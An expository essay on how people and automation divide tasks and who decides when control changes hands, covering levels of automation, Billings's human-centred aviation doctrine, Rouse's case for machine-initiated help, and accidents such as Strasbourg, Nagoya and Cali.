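# Human-centred versus machine-initiated automation: who should decide and act in human-machine systems

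## How people and machines divide a task, and who decides when the division changes

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task a person does and which parts a machine does. The designers of an aircraft cockpit, a reactor control room or a car with driver assistance all have to make it. They can fix the division when they design the equipment, but much modern automation lets it change during operation, as when a pilot hands the aircraft to the autopilot and later takes it back, or a car brakes because its driver has not. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have argued for decades over whether the machine may ever decide when such a change happens.

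### The Fitts list and its limits

Discussions of the subject usually start from a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which advised a US planning board on what controllers and pilots should do in a future system and what the equipment should do. The ten psychologists thought people were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant things from years of memory, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at quick and forceful responses, repetitive work, calculation, holding information briefly and then clearing it, and doing many things at once. Their evidence on speed included a set of flight trials in which pilots who had lost their bearings under a blindfold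 took about a second and a half to begin moving the controls once they saw their instruments.

This comparison became known as the Fitts list. It came with the caveat that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. The caveat was warranted, because machines have since taken over a good part of what the list classed as human strengths, including much pattern recognition.

A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two other traditional methods. One is to automate everything engineers know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The other is to automate only where a machine costs less than an employee. Neither accounts for what the remaining job is like for the person doing it. The Fitts method is better in that respect, but critics found the list too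 general to use. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who shaped much of the field's vocabulary, pointed out that a designer would need data on the particular context, most of which do not exist.

Even with better data, a problem would remain because a person's advantage over the machine does not always hold. Operators tire after long shifts, and they may make poor judgements when they have two seconds rather than a minute.

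An airliner's autopilot shows the problem with a fixed division. Among other jobs, it can handle lateral navigation, which keeps the aircraft on its route to left and right, and vertical navigation, which manages climb and descent. Pilots usually do both during takeoff. In the climb they may steer the route themselves and leave the vertical part to the automation; in cruise they often hand over both; during descent they may take either one back. A designer who had to choose one permanent division would have four options by Inagaki's count, none of them practical: automate neither job, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both for the entire flight.

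Fitts and colleagues also noticed that people who monitor equipment and rarely have to act grow bored and inattentive, and that some fall asleep. Yet a controller who must take over in an emergency needs to know the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. The psychologists therefore proposed that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a pilot or controller to break a basic safety rule, for example by putting two aircraft into the same block of space. Later writers cite the 1951 report mostly as the classic case for a fixed division of labour, but it also contains an early argument for letting a machine overrule a person. The chairman of the sponsoring committee warned in his foreword that readers might dispute the proposal that machines should monitor people.

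Later research makes this worry more exact with two concepts, workload and situation awareness. Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity their current tasks take up. Situation awareness is noticing what matters, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Automation that takes over a person's tasks lowers workload, but it can also lower situation awareness. In the survey by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens writes that this happens because people check less when they rely on a machine, and because they remember an action less well when it was not their own idea. Lower awareness becomes a problem when the automation fails and the person has to step in. Wickens adds that the trade-off is far from inevitable, and that good displays and training may soften it.

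### Trading, sharing and adaptive automation

A person and a machine can trade control of a function or share it. Pilots trade control with the autopilot when they hand over navigation and later take it back. In sharing, the person and machine work on the same function at once. For example, power steering extends what the driver's arms can do, and a lane-keeping system relieves the driver of some effort by adding a little turning force at the wheel. A driver and a car can also split the job of driving, with the driver steering while the car holds its speed.

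Whether shared or traded control is safer on the road remains an open question, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats it as a matter for debate. Authority is harder to settle in traded control because it involves a handover, so a designer must specify when the handover happens, which side receives the function, and who makes the decision.

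The idea that a machine might manage such handovers came out of a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. The engineers wanted artificial intelligence in the cockpit and at first gave little thought to how pilots would deal with it. They then ran into cases where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. William Rouse, who worked on the problem, began to ask why a function should be assigned strictly to one of them when either could often do it acceptably.

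The result was adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the task changes during operation as the situation or the person's state changes. Inagaki insists that the change must follow some criterion of safety, performance or workload. Inagaki's example of a change that doesn't is a crew who have set up an automatic landing on one runway. Because of strong wind, the air traffic controller sends them to the opposite runway, which lies beyond mountains and lacks the equipment for an automatic landing. The pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure. This allocation is dynamic but not adaptive, since the pilots did not take control because they were better placed to fly. If anything, the change gave them extra work when they could least handle it. An adaptive system needs a trigger, which may be an event, a measurement of the person or a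 prediction from a model.

The word "adaptive" has two senses in this literature. In the narrow sense, it covers only systems that make the change themselves, while systems that change only when the person tells them to are called "adaptable". In the broad sense, "adaptive" covers both. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, report the narrow usage but adopt the broad one, and extend it to changes in what a display shows, such as a car's map that zooms out at motorway speed. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, write "adaptive or adaptable" and contrast the pair with "static" automation. An experiment that favours "adaptive automation" in the broad sense may provide no evidence about whether the person or the machine should initiate changes. "Machine-initiated"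 and "human-initiated" are safer terms for the two types, with "adaptive automation" covering both.

### Ten levels and four functions

The standard way to describe how much a machine does by itself is a ten-step scale. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the simplified form that Sheridan later gave it, the steps run as follows:

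1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The machine lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a short list.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It announces what it will do, and does it unless the person vetoes in time.
7. It acts, and then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person.
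10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no notice of the person.

The dispute over authority begins between levels 5 and 6. If the person does not respond, the machine waits at level 5 but acts at level 6. A person who is overloaded, confused or unconscious is likely not to respond, so the two designs behave differently in just the situations that worry both camps. Writers on aviation call the level 5 arrangement management by permission and the level 6 arrangement management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the machine does not wait for an answer.

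Inagaki holds that the person has final authority over what the system does up to level 5, and that designs at level 6 and above break the human-centred principle. Level 6 seems less clear-cut, because the person can still veto the action. How useful the veto is depends on how long the person has to use it and whether they have enough attention left to do so.

Aegis, the air-defence system of US warships, divides the work between operator and machine differently depending on its mode. In one mode, the machine prepares the weapon and an operator has to press the fire button. In another, the system defends the ship without any action by the operator, because an incoming threat may leave too little time for the operator to act.

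A single level seldom describes a whole system, though. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, detects when another aircraft is too close and recommends one manoeuvre, a climb or a descent. That is level 4 for choosing, but TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. The US Army's THAAD missile-defence system is more automated. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, it has fairly high automation in gathering, analysing and choosing, but low automation in acting, so a human controls the launch.

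People rarely object to highly automated information gathering, even when the machine withholds something. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, an airliner's warning system may keep the fire bell silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, without first asking the pilots. Sheridan recalled that, after much debate, a US National Research Council committee on future air traffic control also favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted to leave decisions to human controllers, apart from certain decision aids.

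Experimental evidence supports treating the functions differently. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a battlefield and match it with a friendly one. Some had an aid that only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others had one of three aids that gave advice by ranking the pairings, offering the best three or naming the best one. Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and the gain grew as the aid narrowed the choice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three advising aids but did not fall with the aid that only gave information. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, presumably because people had learned to rely on it. These results give a performance-based reason, separate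 from any principle, for keeping a person's own judgement in risky choices. They bear less directly on emergencies in which the person has no time to judge.

The scale has its critics. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a technical report from the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, treats a level as only a convenient label for a range of similar relationships between people and automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what people observe there. The differences between levels also vary in kind. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the person gets, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale still works well enough as a shorthand for where authority passes between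 person and machine, and nearly everyone in the dispute uses it.

### Starting a change, stopping it and answering for it

Arguments about who is "in control" often treat three questions as one: who starts a change of control, who can stop it, and who is responsible for the result. The answers can differ within one system. Some combat aircraft have an automatic system to prevent them from flying into the ground, which Inagaki places at level 6 on the scale. The computer first warns the pilot to pull up, then takes control and flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond. The machine starts the change of control, but the pilot can prevent it by pulling up hard. The scale's levels do not specify who is responsible if the recovery goes wrong.

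Feigh and colleagues similarly distinguish assignment (who performs a function), authority (who can change how it is performed, including who performs it) and responsibility (who answers for the outcome). Problems arise when one party has authority and another has responsibility. If a machine can control how a pilot flies, but the pilot must still answer for the flight, the pilot may be unable to do what the job requires. David Woods, a researcher on human error, called this a double bind.

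Researchers disagree about where responsibility lies. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that ultimate responsibility always rests with the human. Feigh and colleagues observe that designers who want to reduce human error are giving automation more responsibility. If people remain responsible for everything while machines start and carry out more of the changes, the double bind will become more common.

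The main positions differ on how far a machine may go in starting a change in who does what, and in resisting a person who wants to stop that change. The human-centred school, represented in aviation by Charles Billings's principles, holds that the person must keep final authority over the machine, including when and how control passes between them. Defenders of machine initiative reply, as Rouse does, that people have the least attention to spare for requesting help when they most need it, so the machine must sometimes step in unasked. Others propose a compromise in which the person gives permission in advance or shares control with the machine.

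## The human-centred view: the person must hold final authority

By the late 1970s, cheap microprocessors had made it practical to automate much of what airline crews did by hand, and rising fuel prices gave airlines a reason to do it. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) cited an analysis in which a 3 per cent saving on fuel could raise one large US carrier's profits by 23 per cent. Wiener and Curry, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, assumed that engineers could by then automate almost any cockpit function. They asked whether engineers should do so, and suspected that cockpit automation had already gone beyond the best level.

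Wiener and Curry doubted that designers could get rid of human error by taking work away from people, but they did not oppose automation. They praised the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew whose aircraft is about to hit terrain. Pilots disliked its false alarms, but crashes into terrain had fallen sharply since the US Congress made the system compulsory in 1974.

One of their cases shows why. In March 1979 a Nord 262, a small propeller airliner, took off from Los Angeles with a device that feathers the propeller of a failed engine, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. The device was meant to keep a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a power loss. A hydraulic hose in its sensing mechanism broke, and it feathered the right propeller although the right engine had lost no power. This led the crew to make the mistake the device was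 designed to prevent. They shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

Wiener and Curry also thought it very hard for a computer to sense when an operator has too much to do. They therefore wanted airlines to train pilots to use automation as a helper, which leaves the pilot to decide whether to ask for help.

### Billings's argument from responsibility

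Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon at NASA, built a full doctrine on this work. The US airlines' trade association had complained that aviation lacked a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, set out to supply one. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
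2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. Nobody can command an operation without being involved in it, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that do.
4. Involvement requires information about the flight, the aircraft and the automation.
5. Because automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it.
6. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable, since a pilot who does not know what normal behaviour looks like cannot recognise a fault.

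Billings added two requirements because people fail too. The machines must monitor the pilot, and each side must have information about the other's next actions: the machines need data on what the pilot intends to do, and the pilot needs to know what the machines are set to do. A captain can delegate nearly everything to the autopilot and stay in command in this sense, provided the captain still follows what it is doing and can take back control.

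The argument depends mainly on the claim that whoever is responsible must also be in command, and two reasons support that claim. One is fairness. Dekker, a former research assistant to Billings, recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* how Billings applied this reasoning to "free flight", a plan under which aircraft would fly random routes. The planners accepted that air traffic controllers would miss some conflicts between such routes and would need automation to find them. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controller responsible, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority.

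The principle seems sound, but there are two ways to satisfy it. Regulators could give the controller authority over the automation, or stop holding the controller responsible for conflicts that only the automation can find. Billings treated the responsibility as fixed because US aviation rules placed it on the pilot and gave the pilot nearly unlimited authority to match, but lawmakers could change those rules.

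The other argument for human authority is practical: automation fails, and digital systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The pilot is there to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep flying until the system works again. A machine that can stop the pilot from doing this removes the protection against its own faults. This argument would hold even if the law changed, but its strength depends on how often machines fail and how well people catch the failures.

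Billings expanded the doctrine into a book, *Aviation Automation*, in 1996, and the doctrine spread beyond aviation. Nelson and Haney, in *Development of a Framework of Human-Centered Automation for the Nuclear Industry*, urged reactor designers to adopt an equivalent before digital systems changed what operators do in control rooms. They summed up the approach as automation that serves the human and does not control them.

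### What can go wrong when the machine decides

A machine that acts unasked will sometimes act because of a fault, as the Nord 262's feathering device did. But false warnings can do as much harm. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver, at around 150 knots, when a false stall warning began to shake the control column. The crew abandoned the takeoff, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and some passengers were injured. The objection that machines fail therefore applies to any unreliable machine, including one that only alerts people.

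Wiener and Curry wrote that if a computer had made the choice to stop or go at Denver, the decision would have belonged to "some distant software designer". Billings likewise argues that limits a pilot cannot override put the designer in ultimate command. The pilot must then answer for a decision that someone else made years earlier without seeing the situation. A defender of machine initiative can reply that the designer had months to consider a choice that the crew at Denver had to make in a split second.

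Watching the machine also takes work. Billings reports field studies in which automation lowered workload in cruise, when pilots had little to do anyway, and raised it in climb and descent, when they were busy. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain that as a situation gets worse, people have to monitor more, communicate more and spread their attention further. If the machine takes effort to use, that effort peaks at the same time. A change that the machine starts by itself adds to the workload, because the pilot has to notice it, work out the reason and decide whether to let it stand. Billings acknowledges that clumsy interfaces, rather than automation itself, might be the cause, so better design could reduce the extra work.

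Machine initiative also makes a system less predictable. Woods and Sarter studied automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Surprises were most likely when the machine acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Machine initiative meets the first of these three conditions by definition, but designers and trainers can work on the other two.

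*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a 1994 test flight at Toulouse that fits the pattern. An Airbus A330 was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute when the crew throttled back one engine to simulate a failure. At the same moment, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for levelling off at the chosen altitude, and the crew did not notice. The autopilot kept to a climb rate calculated for two engines, and the nose rose to 31.6 degrees. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the crew could no longer regain control.

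Billings expected this problem to grow as machines became more adaptive. A system that adjusts itself to circumstances behaves in more ways, so pilots find it harder to tell a correct action from a fault. He wanted pilots to have a range of options, but thought systems that make decisions should probably not adapt by themselves.

Designers also cannot foresee everything. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight, and the aircraft lost the hydraulic power that moved its controls. The crew steered to Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived. Billings cites this case and the failure of a Boeing 747 cargo door the same year as reasons to keep people in a central role. This is the human-centred school's strongest argument, but it does not apply to emergencies that designers can foresee, such as an aircraft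 seconds from hitting a hillside.

### Strasbourg and Nagoya

Two Airbus crashes became standard evidence in this debate. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon hit a wooded mountain while approaching Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The aircraft had been descending at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the normal rate for that approach.

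Inagaki gives the usual explanation, that the pilot meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same knob sets vertical speed, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The crew did not notice until the last second. However, the investigators never reached a definitive account of how the descent rate came about, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, and Flight International reports only that the crew "may have" set the switch wrongly. The investigators did think that the design of the controls for the autopilot's vertical modes could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*.

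Even on the usual explanation, the machine at Strasbourg carried out a setting that the crew had made and initiated nothing itself. The crash is stronger evidence for Billings's demand that pilots be informed and able to monitor than for his demand that they hold authority. The captain had overridden an autopilot seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began to descend at 5,000 feet a minute for reasons that nobody could later explain. Nothing suggests that he lacked the power to do so again, but according to Inagaki he did not know that he needed to.

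The Strasbourg crash also supports the case for machine-initiated automation, because a ground proximity warning system might have alerted the crew in time. The airline had chosen not to fit one because of the system's many false alarms, and the French regulator did not require it.

On 26 April 1994, the pilots and autopilot of a China Airlines A300 worked against each other during an approach to Nagoya. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, the manoeuvre for breaking off a landing and climbing away. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the crew then engaged the autopilots with the go-around mode still active. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend, despite strong resistance. This moved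 the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, towards nose-down. The autopilot, however, drove the stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, all the way to nose-up. No warning alerted the crew to the conflict. The captain took over and decided to go around, but the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

Nagoya is much better evidence for final authority, because the machine worked against the person trying to overrule it. Pushing on the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode. Airbus had already issued a modification that would have made it do so above 400 feet, but had only recommended it, and China Airlines had not installed it. Regulators made the modification mandatory after the crash. The commission wanted Airbus to go further, so that a pilot who pushed hard enough could safely take control at any height and in any phase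 of flight.

The commission's twelve contributing factors also include poor coordination between the two pilots and their weak grasp of the go-around mode and the override. One factor involved the automation acting without a command from the crew. As the aircraft neared a stall, a protection called alpha floor added thrust, which pitched the badly trimmed aircraft up further and left the crew less time to recover.

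The two crashes offer little direct evidence about machines taking over a task when they judge that the crew needs help, because neither crash involved such a takeover. They support the narrower conclusion that people need to know what the automation is doing and need an override that works. Woods and Sarter interpret such accidents similarly, blaming a breakdown in coordination between crew and automation rather than the crew or the amount of automation.

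### What Billings concedes

Billings accepted that some automation should act without a person's approval. He wrote that automation must do tasks that are so time-critical that people may be unable to do them well. Yaw dampers, which suppress a side-to-side oscillation too quick for pilots to control, work by themselves on all jet airliners. Aviation relies on automatic landing in the worst visibility. Billings even saw the value of automatic feathering, which helped the pilots of some aircraft that were very hard to control after an engine failure on takeoff, although he noted that, once armed, it acts without telling the pilot first and takes away part of the pilot's authority.

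Billings also wanted machines to monitor people. Twice, pilots of twin-engined airliners had shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the engines' electronic controllers. A computer could easily catch such a mistake. Billings leaned towards having it ask for confirmation, since refusing outright would again limit the pilot.

Billings goes further in his rule on subordination, under which automation should never assume command except in situations its designers have defined in advance. Even then, the pilot must be able to countermand it easily. A machine may therefore start a change without asking, as long as the person can stop it. Inagaki reads the human-centred principle more strictly. In his view, every design from level 6 upwards breaks it, including some that Billings's text permits.

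The pilot keeps only the power to stop the machine, and using it takes time. If a task is too fast for a pilot to perform, it is usually too fast to review as well. The pilot's authority over the feathering device is limited to arming it before takeoff and undoing the result afterwards. Overriding a slower device can also be impractical. The Piper Arrow, a light aircraft, had a device that automatically lowered the landing gear when speed and power dropped. A pilot flying slowly on purpose had to keep pressing a bypass switch, which was difficult when the flying already took both hands.

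Billings thus treats the person's final authority as a strong presumption, not an absolute rule. Designers should not take away the pilot's power to exceed normal limits without "truly compelling reasons", and where they have to compromise, they should err towards keeping the person in the loop. This position is reasonable but weaker than the slogan that the human must be in command. It also leaves open which reasons are compelling, which is most of what the two camps disagree about.

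### Human flexibility and the AI of 2026

Billings also based his case for a human commander on the limits of computers. People can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and form new concepts. He thought these abilities gave aviation a flexibility that "cannot now, and may never, be attained by computational systems". He believed that computers in 1991 could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood fields.

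As of late 2026, AI systems have solved previously unsolved problems, including long-standing ones in mathematics, so "may never" is no longer correct as a claim about their ability to solve new problems.

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no benchmark comes close to demonstrating that level of reliability. A mathematician can also check a proof with a program and discard it if it is wrong, whereas a command to an aircraft's controls takes effect at once. Pilots have little time to reconsider. Inagaki notes that they have five seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance instruction.

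More capable systems may make Billings's other requirements harder to meet. A pilot can learn how a simple autopilot behaves, but will struggle to predict a system that works out a new answer each time. Billings warned that a machine's poor decision might be much harder for people to detect than a malfunctioning component.

But a fair comparison with people must include human error, which by Billings's own figure contributes to roughly two-thirds of airline accidents. The Sioux City crew was outstanding, so its performance doesn't show how crews do on average. If an AI system saved more flights than crews do across a wide range of realistic failures, the practical argument for human command would be much weaker. The argument from fairness would remain until someone settled who is accountable for the machine's actions.

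### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on user interfaces, restated the human-centred view for modern AI in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He thinks scales like Sheridan and Verplank's mislead designers because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and wants most products to score high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture, presses the shutter and can change the settings.

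This is close to Billings's captain, who delegates without giving up command, and it has much the same exception. Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers in the corner for high automation and low human control, because they must act faster than anyone could approve. The camera is an easy case because it can wait for the photographer without causing harm. A driver two or three seconds from a stopped lorry falls between the camera and the airbag, because the driver still has time to brake but may not have seen the lorry.

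## The case for machine initiative: people are busiest when they most need help

A driver who has not seen a stopped lorry will not ask the car to brake. The case for machine initiative is that people who need help may not ask for it, either because they haven't noticed the danger or because they are too busy. The argument dates from a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, long before cars could brake by themselves.

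### Two sensible plans that clash

*Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes the Illinois group's simulated single-seat fighter. The pilot steered by following a bar on a screen and also had to watch two engines and a fuel system for faults. A program named Gremlin created the faults by jamming pumps and valves or setting an engine on fire. Another program, CADM (computer-aided decision-making), looked for faults and tried to correct them.

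CADM acted without being asked. It went down a list of remedies and applied the first suitable one. If a remedy involved a switch the pilot had changed within the last minute, CADM looked for a different remedy, and it asked the pilot's permission only if it found none. The group wanted to spare the pilot work. They thought a pilot who had to discuss every minor matter with the computer might be busier than one with no computer.

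The 1975 report gives a hypothetical case of pilot and computer coming into conflict, which Chien and colleagues call "perhaps unrealistic". An aircraft is out of balance because of how its fuel is distributed. The pilot decides to dump fuel while the computer decides to re-route it. Either remedy might have worked alone, but together they waste fuel and leave the aircraft unbalanced. The group called this "competitive intelligence". In unhurried work the pilot and the computer could compare plans, and the pilot would probably have the last word, but they have no time to do so in a fast-moving flight.

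Giving the pilot and the computer completely separate jobs would prevent such clashes, but an aircraft's systems depend on each other too much for that. The pilot could instead memorise the computer's procedures, but that would require more training and more work. The group preferred to have the computer track what the pilot was doing and adapt its own actions. The division of labour could then change during the flight, with the computer taking on more when the pilot was busy and less when the pilot was not. Rouse (1975), in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, contrasted this with a fixed division. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, reported that in simulations the whole system performed better when the computer's strategy depended on the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and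 the computer itself.

The group then tested the idea on people. *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, by Chu and Rouse, describes an experiment in which eight engineering students flew a simulated airliner and dealt with six subsystems that occasionally needed attention. The computer took over some of the subsystem work once enough had piled up. In some runs, it also stepped in earlier whenever the autopilot had failed and the student had to fly by hand. Before acting, the computer flashed the subsystem's name for four seconds so that the student could claim the job, and the student could override the computer afterwards. Computer help improved performance and the students' ratings, and the earlier help shortened delays further.

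This was encouraging, but Chu and Rouse's computer made no mistakes. They also compared its help only with no help, and not with help that the students could call for themselves. The experiment therefore shows that well-timed help is useful, which few people would dispute, but it does not show whether the machine has to initiate it.

### The Pilot's Associate

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the idea further in the Pilot's Associate programme, which aimed to build a set of cooperating expert systems for a combat cockpit. According to Inagaki, the systems were to assess the aircraft and the world outside, respond to immediate threats, work out how the threats affected the mission plan, and give the pilot information when needed.

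A system with these abilities could have done much by itself, but the programme normally required the pilot's consent. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, explain that people in the programme considered consent crucial to keeping pilots aware of the situation and willing to accept the system. They envisaged action without consent only if failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. On the ten-level scale, this is roughly level 5 in ordinary circumstances and level 7 or above in an emergency.

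Rouse recalled that when the Illinois group first described adaptive automation to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the comments ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots quite positive, though still conservative. Requiring the pilot's consent made the idea easier to accept, but it also meant that a pilot under attack might have to read and approve the computer's proposals, the kind of work Rouse thought an overloaded pilot could not do.

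### Rouse's argument

Rouse stated the argument most directly in a 1988 article, *Adaptive aiding for human/computer control*. He wrote that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". In steps:

1. Asking for help, telling the helper what to do and checking its work all take mental capacity.
2. People need help most when their tasks are already using nearly all of their capacity.
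3. At such moments they are therefore unlikely to have enough left to ask, instruct and check.
4. A helper that waits for a request will often stand idle when it would be most useful.
5. In some situations, then, the helper has to start the change itself.

Rouse also made a stronger claim, that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. This is true only if getting help takes nearly as much attention as doing the task. Nobody can measure attention precisely, but suppose a task needs an amount *t* of a pilot's attention, getting help with it needs *h*, and the pilot has *s* to spare. If *s* is at least *t*, the pilot can do the task alone. If *s* is less than *h*, the pilot cannot ask for help. A helper that waits for requests is useful when *h* ≤ *s* < *t*, and this range almost disappears only if *h* is close to *t*.

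Whether Rouse's claim holds depends on the task. It holds if, for example, the right engine catches fire while a pilot in the Illinois simulator is struggling to hold a course. The pilot has to notice the loss of power, find the cause, and then throttle back the engine, switch off its fuel pump or close the valves that feed it. Noticing and diagnosing the fault are the hard part. A pilot who has to name the fault before the computer will deal with it has already done that part, and needs only one more key press to switch off the pump.

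But suppose the same pilot wants to hand over the steering to think about the engine. Switching on an autopilot takes a moment and can save minutes of continuous effort, so *h* is tiny compared with *t*, and even a busy pilot has time to do it. A general "help" button would also be quick to use if the computer could diagnose the problem, provided that the pilot knew something was wrong.

### Too fast, too busy, unaware or unconscious

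People fail to ask for help for several reasons, and the argument is much better for some of them than for others.

A missile may be so close that even an idle and fully alert operator would react too late. A machine must then act alone because human reactions are too slow, and workload has little to do with it. Billings had already accepted automation for time-critical tasks. Designers also tend to know about such events in advance, so a person can often decide beforehand whether to switch the protection on.

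Rouse mainly wrote about people who have time but no attention to spare. For them, the case for machine initiative depends on how much effort it takes to ask for help, and designers can reduce that effort. Overload is therefore a weaker basis for machine initiative than it first appears, even though the argument is named after it.

People who are unaware of a danger won't ask for help, however easy it is to ask. In *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, Andes and Rouse (1992) therefore advise that an aid should do the adapting where users are unlikely to notice the need or be able to make the change. Often the machine should only warn the person and leave the action to them, as a defender of human authority might argue, but even then the machine must initiate the warning. The case for letting the machine act also requires that a warning would come too late or go unheeded.

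An unconscious pilot cannot ask for help, approve it or respond to a warning, and a single-seat aircraft has nobody else on board to do so. For the pilot to survive, the machine has to act without being asked, however good the controls are. It may be hard for the machine to distinguish a pilot who has fainted from one who is deliberately doing nothing. The automatic ground-collision system on combat aircraft does not need to make this distinction, because it takes over whatever the reason for the pilot's inaction.

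So Rouse's conclusion is strongest for people who are unaware or incapacitated, and in those cases it depends little on his premises about mental workload. A pilot with nothing to do in cruise may fail to notice a slow leak, and that pilot needs the machine to start the change as much as an overloaded pilot does.

### The speed brakes at Cali

Inagaki uses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, to make the case for automatic action. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag and reduce lift, to descend. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they began an escape climb at once but did not retract the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the brakes had retracted automatically when the pilot applied maximum thrust.

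The case shows that people can need help without noticing. The crew understood the warning and reacted promptly, but the brakes were still extended from earlier, which worked against their new plan. It would make little sense to expect them to ask for help with the brakes, since anyone who remembered the brakes could have retracted them.

It is less certain that retracting the brakes automatically would have saved the aircraft. That depends on how soon they would have retracted, how much more height the 757 would then have gained and how high the terrain ahead was. Inagaki does not calculate this and cites only a 1996 press article. The example is therefore better evidence that machine initiative can be sensible than that it would have prevented this crash.

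Automatically retracting the speed brakes when the pilot applies maximum thrust is a modest proposal. Inagaki finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once, so the mechanism would be carrying out the pilot's latest intention and cancelling an earlier one. If it retracted the brakes wrongly, the pilot could extend them again. Such a mechanism could fit within the exception that Billings made for predefined situations. The Cali accident does not support letting a machine decide, against the pilot's evident wishes, what the aircraft should do next.

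### How much does one button press cost?

Evidence from real cockpits broadly supports Rouse's argument, despite the obvious objection that a well-designed request takes a fraction of a second. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. If the plan changes during the approach, the crew have to reprogram it at one of the busiest times of the flight. Pilots usually switch the automation off at that point and fly the approach by hand, because instructing it takes too much effort.

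That system, however, required a lot of typing, so its failure is a reason to shorten instructions as well as to let machines act unasked. A single button press can be enough when the machine has only one thing to do or can determine what is needed. But a button doesn't help someone who doesn't think to press it, and people may not think of it even when they know it is there. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, tired participants became less likely to switch on automation meant to help them.

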